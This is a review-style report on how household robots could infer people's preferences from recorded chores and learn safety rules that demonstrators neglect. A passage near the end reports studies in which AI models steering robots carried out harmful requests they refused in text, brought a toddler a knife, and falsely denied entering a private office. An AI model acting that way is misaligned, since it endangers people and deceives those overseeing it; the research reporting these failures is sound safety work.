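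A robot can also treat false beliefs as possible but unlikely. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a parent who cares about safety wrongly thinks the kettle is spill-proof. With the utilities used earlier, five trips past the child favour "speed only" by about 20 to 1, compared with 8,700 to 1 if the robot ignores this possibility. More trips would barely change the odds, because a parent with this belief would keep taking the short route too.

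It also matters whether a false belief lasts, because only a lasting one can explain years of the same behaviour. If the parent instead has a 5 percent chance on each trip of wrongly thinking that the child is upstairs, five short trips favour "speed only" by about 2,800 to 1.

If the belief is lasting, the answer depends almost entirely on the assumed 5 percent. More video of the same route won't improve the answer, but video of other actions might. A parent who thinks the kettle is spill-proof has no reason to hold it away from their own legs, so one who always does probably knows it can spill.

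## How can habits, impatience and attitudes to risk be told from preferences?

People can know all the relevant facts and still act against what they want. They repeat what they did yesterday, give in to whatever is close at hand, or turn down a gamble they would recommend to a friend. A robot might recognise this if it sees the same person in several situations. But people also choose many of their habits and shortcuts, so a robot that corrected all of them would often be wrong.

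### How much of daily life is habit?

Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, gave students wristwatches that chimed every hour and asked them to write down what they were doing and thinking. They counted a behaviour as a habit if the student did it almost every day and usually in the same place. By that definition, habits made up 35 percent of behaviours in a study of 70 students and 43 percent in a study of 209. Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005), in *Changing circumstances disrupting habits*, report a figure of 47 percent from a later diary study of people in the wider community.

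In the larger student study, 46 percent of the entries about eating, drinking and cooking were habits, compared with 21 percent of those about cleaning. The cleaning figure is rough, because cleaning made up only 1 percent of all entries and students may clean less regularly than other people. Still, a robot probably shouldn't assume the same strength of habit for every chore.

Someone who does something every day in the same place may well want to do it every day. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) prompted 105 people six times a day for a week to report whether habit had started their current behaviour and whether they intended it. Participants reported that habit had started 65 percent of their behaviours and that they intended 76 percent. According to the University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study*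 (2025), 46 percent were both habitual and intended. These figures imply that people intended about 71 percent of the behaviours habit started and about 86 percent of the rest. A robot that ignored all habitual behaviour would therefore mostly ignore things people meant to do.

### Two accounts of making coffee

Psychologists disagree about how people carry out a routine such as making coffee. Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice proposed that people store routines as schemas nested within larger ones, such as "add sugar" within "make coffee". A schema becomes more active when the larger task calls for it or when a relevant object is in view, and it suppresses competing schemas. The most active schema controls what the person does next. *Role of Frontal Functions in Executing Routine Sequential Tasks* (Niki, Kumada and colleagues, 2019) describes a separate attention system that influences this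 competition when the routine doesn't suit the situation.

On this account, objects in view cause slips when attention wanders. Someone making tea may see the coffee jar and add coffee. Niki and colleagues cite a patient with damage to the left frontal lobe who added no unnecessary steps to a routine task when only the required objects were present, but added a few when related objects were also present.

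In 2004, Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut showed that a program could make simulated coffee and tea without schemas. They trained a recurrent neural network, whose internal state carries information from one step to the next, to predict the next action in each task. When they added random noise to this state, the network made mistakes mostly where the two tasks looked alike. After the network added sugar, for example, the noise could corrupt the information about which drink it was making, and it would put cream in the tea. It was more likely to switch by mistake to the task it had been trained on more.

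To find slips, a robot could look for distracting objects nearby and for steps that two routines share. The schema and network accounts differ more over what the robot could infer. If people use schemas, each step has a goal, and the robot can try to work out which goal was active. Botvinick and Plaut's network had no representation of wanting coffee, and its training closely resembled behavioural cloning. If people work like this network during a routine, there may be no goal behind each movement, and the robot may need to look for the goal in their reasons for adopting the routine.

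### When people no longer want the outcome

Psychologists test for habits by making an outcome less valuable and seeing whether the behaviour continues. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the standard test, called outcome devaluation. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then let it eat its fill of pellets, or make it feel sick after eating them, and return it to the lever, which now delivers nothing. A moderately trained rat presses less than before, but a rat trained for a very long time keeps pressing even though it no longer wants the pellets.

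Neal, Wood and colleagues found in *The Pull of the Past* (2011) that people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate as much of it stale as fresh, but only when they were in a cinema. When people had to eat with their non-dominant hand, even those with strong habits ate much less of the stale popcorn, USC reported.

However, habits don't always determine what people do. In *Do habits always override intentions?*, people with stronger snacking habits ate more snacks, but people who intended to avoid snacks ate fewer.

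Researchers have had trouble producing habits in the laboratory. In one of five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues, people pressed keys to earn M&Ms or popcorn. One group trained for a day and made about 2,100 presses each, while another trained for three days and made about 11,400 each. After eating their fill of one snack, both groups cut back similarly on pressing for it. De Wit and colleagues suggest that healthy people may form habits in such tasks but easily override them.

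Some people keep pressing, perhaps because they still want the snack. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that people whose liking for the snack had fallen less also changed their behaviour less. In their own experiment, the rewards were money, and they turned one into a loss. Of the 52 people with longer training, 40 adjusted their behaviour strongly, as did 31 of the 55 with shorter training, or about two thirds overall. Longer training therefore didn't make people look more habitual.

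Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to more convincing evidence from tests under time pressure. In one, people practised pressing a key for each picture, and the experimenters then changed the correct key for some pictures. Longer practice led to more presses of the old key, but only when people had very little time to respond. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* also reports success with a phone app that people used in daily life. But Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that a different test, in which pressing a key prevents a reward, also failed to detect habits.

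A kitchen with a phone ringing may be more like the tests under time pressure than the self-paced ones. But these experiments don't measure how often habit governs a chore, and a robot would need that figure for a calculation like the earlier one about the kettle.

### What a robot could observe instead

Suppose a person still makes coffee for two after their partner has moved out. They may be acting from habit, they may like a second cup, or they may wrongly think the machine needs that much water. The table shows what they would probably do under each explanation when something changes.

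| Change | Habit | Likes a second cup | Thinks the machine needs the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| They use the same kind of machine in a friend's kitchen | Often makes one cup | Makes two | Makes two |
| Someone reminds them that they are the only one drinking | Makes one today, but two again next week | Makes two | Makes two |
| Someone shows them that the machine works with less water | May make one today, but two again next week | Makes two | Makes one from then on |
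| The phone rings as they start | Makes two more often than usual | Makes two | Makes two |

The popcorn experiments support the first row most directly. But being in a friend's kitchen changes more than the cues for a habit, since a guest may also be more careful or make less coffee to be polite. Seeing several changes that point to the same explanation would help.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' results suggest that the robot also has to check whether the outcome has lost its value for this person. If the former partner still comes for coffee on Sundays, making two cups that day is neither a habit nor a mistake. A company paying people to film chores could ask some of them to repeat a chore in another kitchen or after a reminder.

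### Impatience

Temptation can make people abandon plans they still think are good. A common model of this is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ steps away is worth $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value, and a larger $k$ means greater impatience. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, they switch to the $100.

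Evans and colleagues model naive and sophisticated planners, the two kinds of impatient demonstrator that Shah and colleagues later simulated. For both, the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, after a delay of $d$, is

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big].$$

The first term is the discounted reward for the action, and the second is the value expected from the next situation $s'$ and action $a'$. A naive planner predicts its next action using delays measured from today, while a sophisticated planner resets the delay to zero, because it will measure delays from the moment it makes that choice.

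In their example, a simulated walker can eat at a doughnut shop or a vegetarian café. Suppose the doughnut is worth 6, the café is worth 10 and $k=1$. The shop is three steps away. The café is four steps away past the shop, or five by a path that avoids it. (These numbers are invented.)

| Where the walker is | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café past the shop | Value of the café by the longer path |
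|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| At the shop door | 6 | 5 | |

The naive planner sets off for the café by a route that passes the doughnut shop and ends up eating a doughnut. The sophisticated planner foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. They have the same preferences, but a robot using the standard model might infer that the first loves doughnuts and the second likes walking.

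Evans and colleagues' program calculates how likely the observed path would be under many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error. In one test, the walker ate doughnuts on two of three trips and took the long way to the café on the other. The program gave a 59 percent probability that the walker preferred the café. A version that did not model impatience inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as an error.

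Evans and colleagues also showed these trips to 50 people, and 54 percent thought the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this is weak evidence that most people would agree with the program, but it suggests that people don't simply count choices.

Another 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had chosen the café before. They rated temptation as the best explanation of the naive path, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the longer one. A further 71 people, who didn't have this background, wrote their own explanations and more often suggested false beliefs or ordinary preferences. For example, the walker might not have known that a nearer doughnut shop was open, or might have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. The program ranked the same three explanations highest for each path.

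Evans and colleagues think temptation ranked lower here because it requires fairly specific preferences. The café has to be attractive enough for the walker to set out for it, but not so attractive that they would walk past the doughnuts. The tests show that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that either set of inferences is right about a real person. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

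Mild impatience may not affect behaviour. In a simulation from *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022), people with weak hyperbolic discounting took the same path as consistent planners, and only those with strong discounting took the inconsistent path.

Someone who keeps the biscuits on a high shelf behind the flour may be acting like the sophisticated planner, making them hard to reach so as to avoid temptation. A robot that assumes the awkward place is an oversight might move the biscuits to the counter, where they are harder to resist.

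### Attitudes to risk

Suppose someone clearing a table can carry all the plates in a single one-minute trip, but with a 5 percent chance of dropping them. Making two trips takes two and a half minutes and is safe. If dropping the plates is as bad as losing 20 minutes, the single trip is equivalent to losing $1 + 0.05 \times 20 = 2$ minutes on average, so a person who cares only about the average would make one trip.

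If the person makes two trips, they may think dropping the plates is as bad as losing more than 30 minutes, or they may act as if the chance of dropping them were above 7.5 percent. A robot deciding whether to spend 25 minutes mending broken plates would need to know which explanation is right.

Risk-sensitive IRL tries to infer the person's costs and their attitude to risk together. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) uses a family of measures in which the person judges an action by its highest average cost over a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of possible probabilities:

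$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \sum_i q_i Z_i,$$

where $Z_i$ is the cost of outcome $i$ and $q_i$ is its probability. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the true probabilities, the person is risk-neutral. If it contains every possible set of probabilities, they consider only the worst case. If the person with the plates allows for up to a 10 percent chance of dropping them, one trip seems to cost three minutes, so they make two.

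In a simulated driving game with ten people, this approach described their behaviour more accurately than a risk-neutral model did, especially when collisions were possible. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning (2017)* proposes a related way to infer loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains.

Varying the odds while keeping the stakes the same helps to separate how much a person minds an outcome from their attitude to risk. If the person would spend ten minutes but not 25 to prevent damage that is sure to happen to the plates, their caution when damage is unlikely probably isn't due to the plates' value. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) chose situations that were likely to reveal more about the limits of $\mathcal{Q}$, and their program learned faster as a result.

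Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, use a different model of risk, called cumulative prospect theory. It transforms each reward $R$ and probability $p$ into how they seem to the person:

$$v(R) = \begin{cases} R^{\alpha} & R \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-R)^{\beta} & R < 0 \end{cases} \qquad w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma})^{1/\gamma}}.$$

When $\alpha$ is below 1, doubling a gain makes it feel less than twice as good. When $\lambda$ is above 1, a loss feels worse than an equal gain feels good. When $\gamma$ is below 1, small probabilities seem larger than they are. A similar formula transforms the probabilities of losses. The model then applies the Boltzmann rule to these perceived values.

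In one study, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. They would get a $500 ticket if they ran a red light, or a fine for returning the car late if they stopped. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5 percent chance of turning red and accelerating was better on average. The prospect-theory model fitted these choices much better than the Boltzmann-rational model. When the light had a 95 percent chance of turning red, stopping was the better choice and the two models did about equally well.

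In another study, people worked with a robot arm to stack cups. A stable tower earned 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 if it stood but collapsed 80 percent of the time. Most of the 50 people surveyed online preferred the stable tower. Most of the ten people who built towers with the robot did too, choosing it in 75 percent of trials. A robot using prospect theory predicted this choice, got in their way less and finished sooner than a robot that predicted they would choose the unstable tower.

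The better fit is partly due to the model's flexibility. In the online study, Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the same choices they used to score them. The model's predictions also depend heavily on its parameters. With Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1992 estimates for gains ($\alpha = 0.88$, $\gamma = 0.61$), the unstable tower has a perceived value of 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, so the model would predict the wrong choice. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and no distortion of probabilities, the values are 2.0 and 4.5. A robot would therefore need to estimate the parameters for the particular people and task.

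Kwon and colleagues also gave their robot the rewards and probabilities in advance, so they tested whether it could predict people's choices rather than infer what people valued. They mostly considered single decisions, and warned that the extra parameters could cause overfitting when data is scarce.

It is also debatable whether the people stacking cups were making a mistake. The stable tower earned 20 points and the unstable one averaged 21, so people who chose the stable tower gave up an average of one point for certainty. Kwon and colleagues call this choice suboptimal, but someone might reasonably prefer it. A robot should respect a wish for fewer broken plates even if the work takes a little longer. If the person is cautious only because they overestimate the chance of dropping the plates, the robot can use the correct probability and still pursue the person's goal.

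### Is a shortcut a preference?

Many shortcuts reflect a real preference for saving effort. Someone who wipes the counter but not behind the toaster may know about the crumbs and think they aren't worth the trouble. A robot could test this by making it easier to clean there. If the person wipes behind the toaster once it is on a sliding tray, they cared about the crumbs, but not enough to lift the toaster every day. Someone who skips that spot from habit might keep skipping it for a while.

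Even then, the robot shouldn't necessarily copy the shortcut. The person took it to save effort, and the robot doesn't get tired. The robot should still consider how much the person values a clean counter, but weigh that against the electricity it uses, the noise it makes and the time the person has to wait, rather than the person's effort.

There is some evidence that habits reveal less about people's values than other behaviour does. In Wood and colleagues' larger study, students rated their habits 0.72 points lower than their other behaviour in importance for their personal goals, on a five-point scale. Students in the smaller study were thinking about something unrelated during 60 percent of their habits. But these results don't show that habits are unwanted. People rarely think about brushing their teeth or see it as an expression of who they are, but most would object if a robot threw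 away their toothbrush.

A habit may also preserve a good solution that the person can no longer explain. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, argue that habits and goals belong to separate systems that interact, while others think habits still depend on goals. But people form habits by repeating what was often rewarded in a given setting, so a habit holds information about what worked there. The students also rated other people and the situation as weaker causes of habits than of other behaviour. People may therefore give a poor answer when asked why they do something habitual, even if there was once a good reason.

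A cook might always open the back door before frying, having forgotten that they started because the smoke alarm used to go off. Opening the door takes the robot five seconds. If there is a 2 percent chance that this prevents a ten-minute disruption, it saves 12 seconds of disruption on average, so the robot should keep doing it. But if someone has since replaced the alarm with one that ignores cooking smoke, the habit is no longer useful.

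The robot could find out by leaving the door closed once, when a false alarm would bother nobody. This test wouldn't work for a habit that prevents a rare accident, because the robot could skip the habit a hundred times without anything going wrong.

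## How can a robot reject an unsafe practice that most people follow?

People often keep up an unsafe practice because nothing has gone wrong yet. To take invented numbers, suppose that carrying a boiling kettle past a toddler causes a scald once in 10,000 trips, and that a family makes three trips a day. About 90 percent of families would get through a year without an accident, so hardly any recordings would contain one. But a million robots that each made three trips a day would cause about 110,000 scalds a year.

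A robot can reject a common but unsafe practice only if it has a safety standard that doesn't depend on what most people do. Inferring people's intentions isn't enough. Most of the cooks the USDA filmed didn't wash their hands after touching raw sausage, and even a robot that understood their intentions perfectly would probably find that some had decided not to bother.

### Learning what people avoid

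A robot can infer some safety rules from behaviour, because people go out of their way to follow them. If everyone walks around a wet patch on the floor, a robot can work out that they are avoiding it. In 2020 the researchers Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry developed a method for this, called constraint inference. The robot already knows the person's main objective, such as reaching the table quickly. It looks for forbidden places or actions that would explain why the person didn't take the best route.

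The method extends maximum entropy IRL. If $C$ is a set of constraints and $R(\xi)$ is the known reward for a movement $\xi$, the probability of the movement is

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi' \text{ obeys } C} e^{R(\xi')}} \quad \text{if } \xi \text{ obeys } C, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

A constraint removes movements from the sum, which makes the remaining ones more probable. The program therefore chooses constraints that rule out movements people would probably have made if they were allowed, but didn't. It adds constraints one at a time and stops when another would barely improve the fit, since otherwise it would forbid every movement missing from the demonstrations.

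With the utilities used earlier, a parent who cares only about speed takes the long route on 27 percent of trips. If the play area is off limits, the parent takes the long route every time. Five long trips in a row therefore favour the off-limits constraint by about 710 to 1. But a short trip has zero probability under that constraint, so the robot would rule the constraint out after seeing one careless parent take the short route.

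Later methods, known as inverse constrained reinforcement learning, use neural networks to represent the constraints, and some allow occasional breaches. One version gives each breach a penalty and assumes that the demonstrators keep their average penalty below a limit. This works when a few demonstrators are careless and most are careful. But if the demonstrators break a rule on 83 percent of occasions, any limit they stay within also allows the robot to break it as often.

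Constraint inference can even produce the opposite of the right rule. Suppose a robot expects cooks to wash their hands 27 percent of the time if washing is merely a nuisance, and never if it is forbidden. If the robot sees ten occasions on which nobody washes, it could conclude that washing is forbidden, because that result is about 23 times as likely under a ban. At the rate in the USDA's kitchens, about 16 percent of random samples of ten occasions would include no attempt at washing.

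The method would work better with demonstrators who avoid the hazard, such as food safety inspectors. But to choose them, the designers must already have decided that inspectors are right about hygiene and most cooks are wrong.

### Learning from simulated accidents

A robot can also learn about danger from simulated accidents. *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learns a chore from one video of a person but checks each movement before making it.

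Software divides the video into steps, such as walking to the sink or grasping a pan, and identifies what each step changed. The robot then tries movements similar to the person's. For every candidate action $a$ in situation $s$, several networks each estimate the probability of one type of failure, and the robot uses the highest estimate:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = \max_i Q_{\text{safe},i}(s,a).$$

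If every candidate looks too dangerous, the robot reverses its last action and tries something else. After 50 reversals, it goes back to the point where it grasped the object and changes its grip. In one task, a person lowered a saucepan into a sink. With the same grip, the robot's arm would have hit the edge of the sink, so the robot gripped the pan from above.

Bahety and colleagues trained the safety networks in a simulator, where a robot could collide with things and drop them without causing real damage. They then tested the real robot five times on each of seven chores, including loading an oven and putting food in a fridge. A person watching judged 0.6 percent of its actions unsafe, compared with 14.2 percent when it explored without the safety networks. It finished every chore in at least two of the five attempts. When the robot only repeated the demonstrated movements, it never completed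 a whole chore, with or without the safety networks.

A robot trained this way could avoid bumping into a shelf even if every demonstrator had bumped into it. But the networks check only for failures the researchers listed: collisions, excessive force, lost grips, dropped objects and joints at their limits. The list doesn't include passing close to a toddler or touching a melon with a dirty gripper. The robot also searches for actions near those in the video, so it can change a dangerous movement but can't add a precaution the person left out. Someone would have to add the handwashing step to the plan, for example.

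### Giving the robot a rule in words

The simplest way to add a missing rule is to state it, but robots that follow other instructions don't reliably follow safety instructions. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) found that telling a vision-language-action model what to avoid can have little effect on its movements, and suggests that such models may not respond to warnings unlike any in their training data.

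They therefore trained a separate safety filter, which receives the camera images and a rule such as "avoid the milk box". The robot's usual policy proposes each action, and the filter replaces the action if it seems likely to break the rule. Let $h(s)$ be the robot's distance from the object minus the smallest distance allowed. The filter is based on

$$V(s) = \min\big\{h(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\big\},$$

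where $f(s,a)$ is the situation that follows action $a$. $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it behaves as safely as it can. For example, suppose a robot carrying a kettle is 30 centimetres from a child, must stay 10 centimetres away and needs 25 centimetres to stop. Its present margin is 20 centimetres, but it will end up 5 centimetres too close whatever it does. A good filter has to step in before that point.

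Tabbara and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated robot arm in two tasks, moving a block to a target area and wiping up dirt, with 50 scenes per task. The arm's usual controller did not account for the rule.

| Setting | Blocks delivered (percent) | Collisions while moving the block (percent) | Dirt wiped (percent) | Collisions while wiping (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 76 | 62 | 84 |
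| Filter with exact object positions | 60 | 46 | 9 | 48 |
| Filter with camera images | 40 | 46 | 6 | 72 |

The filter prevented some collisions but made the arm much worse at cleaning. When the filter relied on the cameras, the arm still hit the named object in 72 percent of the wiping trials and left almost all the dirt.

The filter did respond to the wording of the rule. The block-moving arm touched the object in 26 percent of trials when the controller steered it towards the one named in the rule, and in 74 percent when the controller steered it towards one the rule didn't mention. The difference nearly disappeared with objects that hadn't appeared in the filter's training, at 52 and 60 percent.

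The rules were also easier to follow than many important kitchen rules, because they only told the arm which object to avoid or pick up next. A rule such as "Keep boiling water away from the child" requires the robot to know what is in the kettle and who the child is. Someone also has to think to state the rule, and a parent who has carried boiling water past the play area for years may not.

### Relying on general knowledge

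Large AI models are trained on a great deal of text about burns, germs and broken glass, so they might recognise hazards that nobody in the household has mentioned. This helps a robot only if the model detects the hazard in the camera images and uses that information to choose a safer action.

Vision-language models have had trouble with the first part, recognizing violations. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven of them on 500 images of a simulated robot, asking whether it had disturbed an object it was told to avoid. The best model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4 percent of the violations and correctly classified 95.2 percent of the safe images. Two others classified every image as safe. Tabbara and colleagues concluded that the models weren't reliable enough to train the filter and used exact distances from the simulator instead.

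SafeCasa was designed to train models for this job. Kim and colleagues made the training videos by adding accidents to safe demonstrations of a robot moving objects around a simulated kitchen. They made the gripper open too early or hold the object loosely, or put an obstacle in its path. The harder test used some of the attempts by the GR00T N1.5 policy described earlier, which two people had labelled safe or unsafe. They had set aside another 80 for further review, for example because the contact was very light or more than one thing went wrong. Each person labelled different tasks, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed.

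Without special training, GPT-5-mini had an F1 score of 56 percent for finding unsafe attempts by the policy. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, improved from 0 to 57 percent after training on SafeCasa. Another, LLaVA-v1.5, improved from 60 to 75 percent on videos similar to its training videos, but only from 51 to 55 percent on the policy's attempts. It may have learned to recognise the artificial accidents better than the natural ones. A robot monitoring itself might score lower than these models did, because the researchers chose the frames of each unsafe video from around the moment of the accident.

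The instructions for these models define an unsafe attempt as one with a visible physical event such as a drop, slip or collision. A robot that went straight from raw sausage to cantaloupe with a dirty gripper would count as safe if it didn't drop anything, and better vision wouldn't change that.

Newer general-purpose models do recognize less visible dangers, at least when asked in writing. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on five harmful requests, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, putting a lithium power bank in water, or mixing ammonia with bleach. The models refused 73 percent of the time when asked for written instructions, but 19 percent of the time when they steered a simulated robot arm using camera images. Six of the models also controlled a real arm this way and refused in 18 percent of 612 trials.

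The models attempted unsafe requests even when they had correct information about the objects. When Sun and colleagues told the models what the objects were and asked for a written plan, the models refused to heat the can in 51 of 70 cases and to put the power bank in water in 68 of 70. When steering the arm with the same information, they never refused either request. On the real robot, Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the ammonia and bleach in 21 trials and still tried to mix the two chemicals in 18 of those trials. Sun and colleagues used only one wording for each request, so the exact rates could change with different phrasing.

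*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, found a similar gap in more ordinary situations. It tested five Claude models in six scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about a scenario and answered in text, but they acted much less safely when they controlled a simulated robot in the same scenario. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office when it knew or suspected that it had. A robot that does this could also give a parent a false answer about which way it had carried the kettle.

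Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the figures don't estimate how often a robot would do these things in a real home. They think the models often failed to understand their surroundings. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because naming the objects barely changed how often the models refused.

Because the models do better in writing, it might help to use them before the robot moves. A model could be given a list of the steps in a recorded breakfast and flag that the cook handled raw sausage and then fruit without washing their hands in between. This would work only if the list were accurate and mentioned the sausage.

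### When the home is unfamiliar

A robot may have the right rule and still fail to apply it in a new situation. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, a position paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot should meet its safety requirements in situations its designers didn't foresee, even if it can't finish the chore. They call this open-world safety.

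Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot's arm could touch nothing except the lamp and still pull the pitcher to the floor, so a check for collisions between the arm and the pitcher would miss the danger. If the robot can't see whether the cord goes through the handle, they recommend that it look from another angle or ask.

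Safety can also depend on what happened earlier. In another example, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and has to stop while rinsing it. Later, someone asks the robot to wipe a pale chair. The cloth may look clean because it is folded, and the robot's records may list the rinsing as done. Tsai and colleagues argue that the robot should treat the cloth as dirty until it has evidence that the cloth is clean. The same approach would suit a gripper that has touched raw meat, because trying to wash it doesn't prove the bacteria are gone. Tsai and colleagues also describe an existing benchmark that checks whether a robot keeps a contaminated tool away from clean surfaces, but it uses a simulator to track contamination, and a real camera can't see bacteria.

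Stopping isn't always safe. If someone cancels a request while the robot is holding a hot drink, the robot still has to put the drink down somewhere sensible. If it notices a child too late, it may have no safe movement left. A safety filter therefore needs to check both that the next action is safe and that the robot will still have a safe action available afterward.

There is some evidence that interpreting a scene is harder for a robot than enforcing the boundaries it infers. Tsai and colleagues cite a four-legged robot that inferred rules from what it saw and stayed out of areas it judged unsafe. In 30 trials, its remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or misplacing a boundary, not from failing to respect a correct one. But this was a small test of navigation, and Tabbara and colleagues' robot arm often hit objects that its filter was supposed to protect.

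### Whose safety standard?

Tsai and colleagues want robots to preserve "specified safety requirements", which leaves open who should specify them. A language-conditioned filter leaves this open too, since it is built to enforce whatever rule it receives. The demonstrator is a poor choice because nobody asked them what risks other families should take.

The resident has a better claim, at least over risks to herself, such as the small risk of food poisoning from runny eggs. Her preference carries much less weight when the eggs are for somebody else. A guest may be pregnant and may not know how the robot cooked the eggs. Guests could accept the risk if somebody told them about it, so the robot could ask how they would like their eggs. A toddler can't accept a risk. Parents accept some risks on a child's behalf, often for good reason, as when they let a four-year-old help chop a banana. But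 the child gains something from chopping the banana, whereas carrying the kettle by the short route risks scalding her to save someone else a few seconds.

Regulators and manufacturers could set minimum protections for other people, which a resident couldn't switch off, and let residents decide the rest. The international standard ISO 13482 is a precedent. Tsai and colleagues explain that it covers hazards that personal-care robots pose to people and, where relevant, to pets and property. But a general standard can't list every pitcher and lamp cord, so the robot would still have to interpret it.

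Letting residents add stricter rules of their own can cause harm, because people are sometimes wrong about what is safe. Someone who believes in rinsing raw chicken would add a rule requiring it, and the rinsing would spread bacteria around the sink. The robot should be able to explain why it objects, and a resident should be able to correct it if it has misunderstood. Official rules also need some interpretation. Advice to wash one's hands for 20 seconds is meant for skin, and a steel gripper might need a different cleaner or a removable cover. To adapt the advice, the robot has to know that the purpose is to keep bacteria off the food.

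A strict standard can also backfire. If a robot refuses to carry boiling water anywhere near a child, it won't scald the child itself, but a parent waiting for tea will probably pick up the kettle and walk through the play area. It would be safer for the robot to offer to carry the kettle around it.

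## Does filtering or ranking demonstrations remove systematic bias?

Robot makers can rank, weight or discard demonstrations to improve a collection without modelling the demonstrators. This removes many faults, including some that a person watching the video would miss. But it won't remove a habit that every demonstrator shares unless somebody counts the habit as a fault.

Suppose 20 people each record ten trips carrying a boiling kettle to the table. They all cut through a toddler's play area, without ever spilling. Now suppose instead that one of the 20 always goes around the play area, so 190 recordings show the short route and ten show the long one. A method that corrected the habit of cutting through would have to favour those ten.

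### Learning from better and worse attempts

In 2019, the computer scientists Daniel Brown, Wonjoon Goo and colleagues introduced T-REX, which learns an objective from attempts that someone has ranked. A network assigns a reward $r(s)$ to each situation $s$, and training adjusts the rewards until better attempts have higher totals. The probability that attempt $B$ ranks above attempt $A$ is

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{\sum_{s \in B} r(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s \in A} r(s)} + e^{\sum_{s \in B} r(s)}}.$$

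The robot then practises to maximise this reward, and may outperform the best demonstrator. Suppose three people wipe a counter and leave 60, 40 and 20 percent of the crumbs. If the network learns that fewer crumbs mean a higher rank, the robot can keep wiping until there are none.

In Atari games and with simulated robots, T-REX often scored more than twice as high as its best demonstration. Those tasks are far simpler than housework, and the scores are now mainly of historical interest. D-REX, from the same year, doesn't need a person to rank the demonstrations. It trains a policy to imitate them, adds increasing numbers of random actions, and ranks the resulting attempts on the assumption that noisier ones are worse.

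If everyone carries the kettle past the child, the reward for doing so adds the same amount to both totals T-REX compares and cancels out, so T-REX learns nothing about whether passing the child is good or bad. If one person goes around, what T-REX learns depends on who ranks the demonstrations. Someone who cares only about how soon the tea arrives will teach the robot to avoid the long route, while someone who is watching the child will teach it to go around.

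D-REX ranks the robot's attempts by how much randomness was added to its actions, so no person is involved who could object to the ranking. Random actions knock the robot off its usual short route, so the noisier attempts follow that route less closely and rank lower. The learned reward may favour the short route for that reason alone. Both conclusions are based on how the methods work, not on an experiment.

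ILEED, which Mark Beliaev and colleagues introduced in 2022, weights people by skill. It learns a single policy $\pi$ together with each demonstrator's expertise in different situations, since someone may be good with knives and clumsy with jars. In a simplified version, person $i$ follows the good policy with probability $\rho_i(s)$ and otherwise picks one of $n$ actions at random:

$$P_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \frac{1 - \rho_i(s)}{n}.$$

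ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, which included robot data and chess. But it treats poor actions as noise, much as the Boltzmann-rational model does, so it can't represent a fault that most people share. Its best explanation of the kettle recordings is that the short route is correct, 19 people are experts and the careful one is choosing at random.

### Keeping predictable recordings

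Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score recordings without any ranking or information about the people. Their method, DemInf, estimates how much each demonstration contributes to the mutual information between situations $S$ and actions $A$:

$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S).$$

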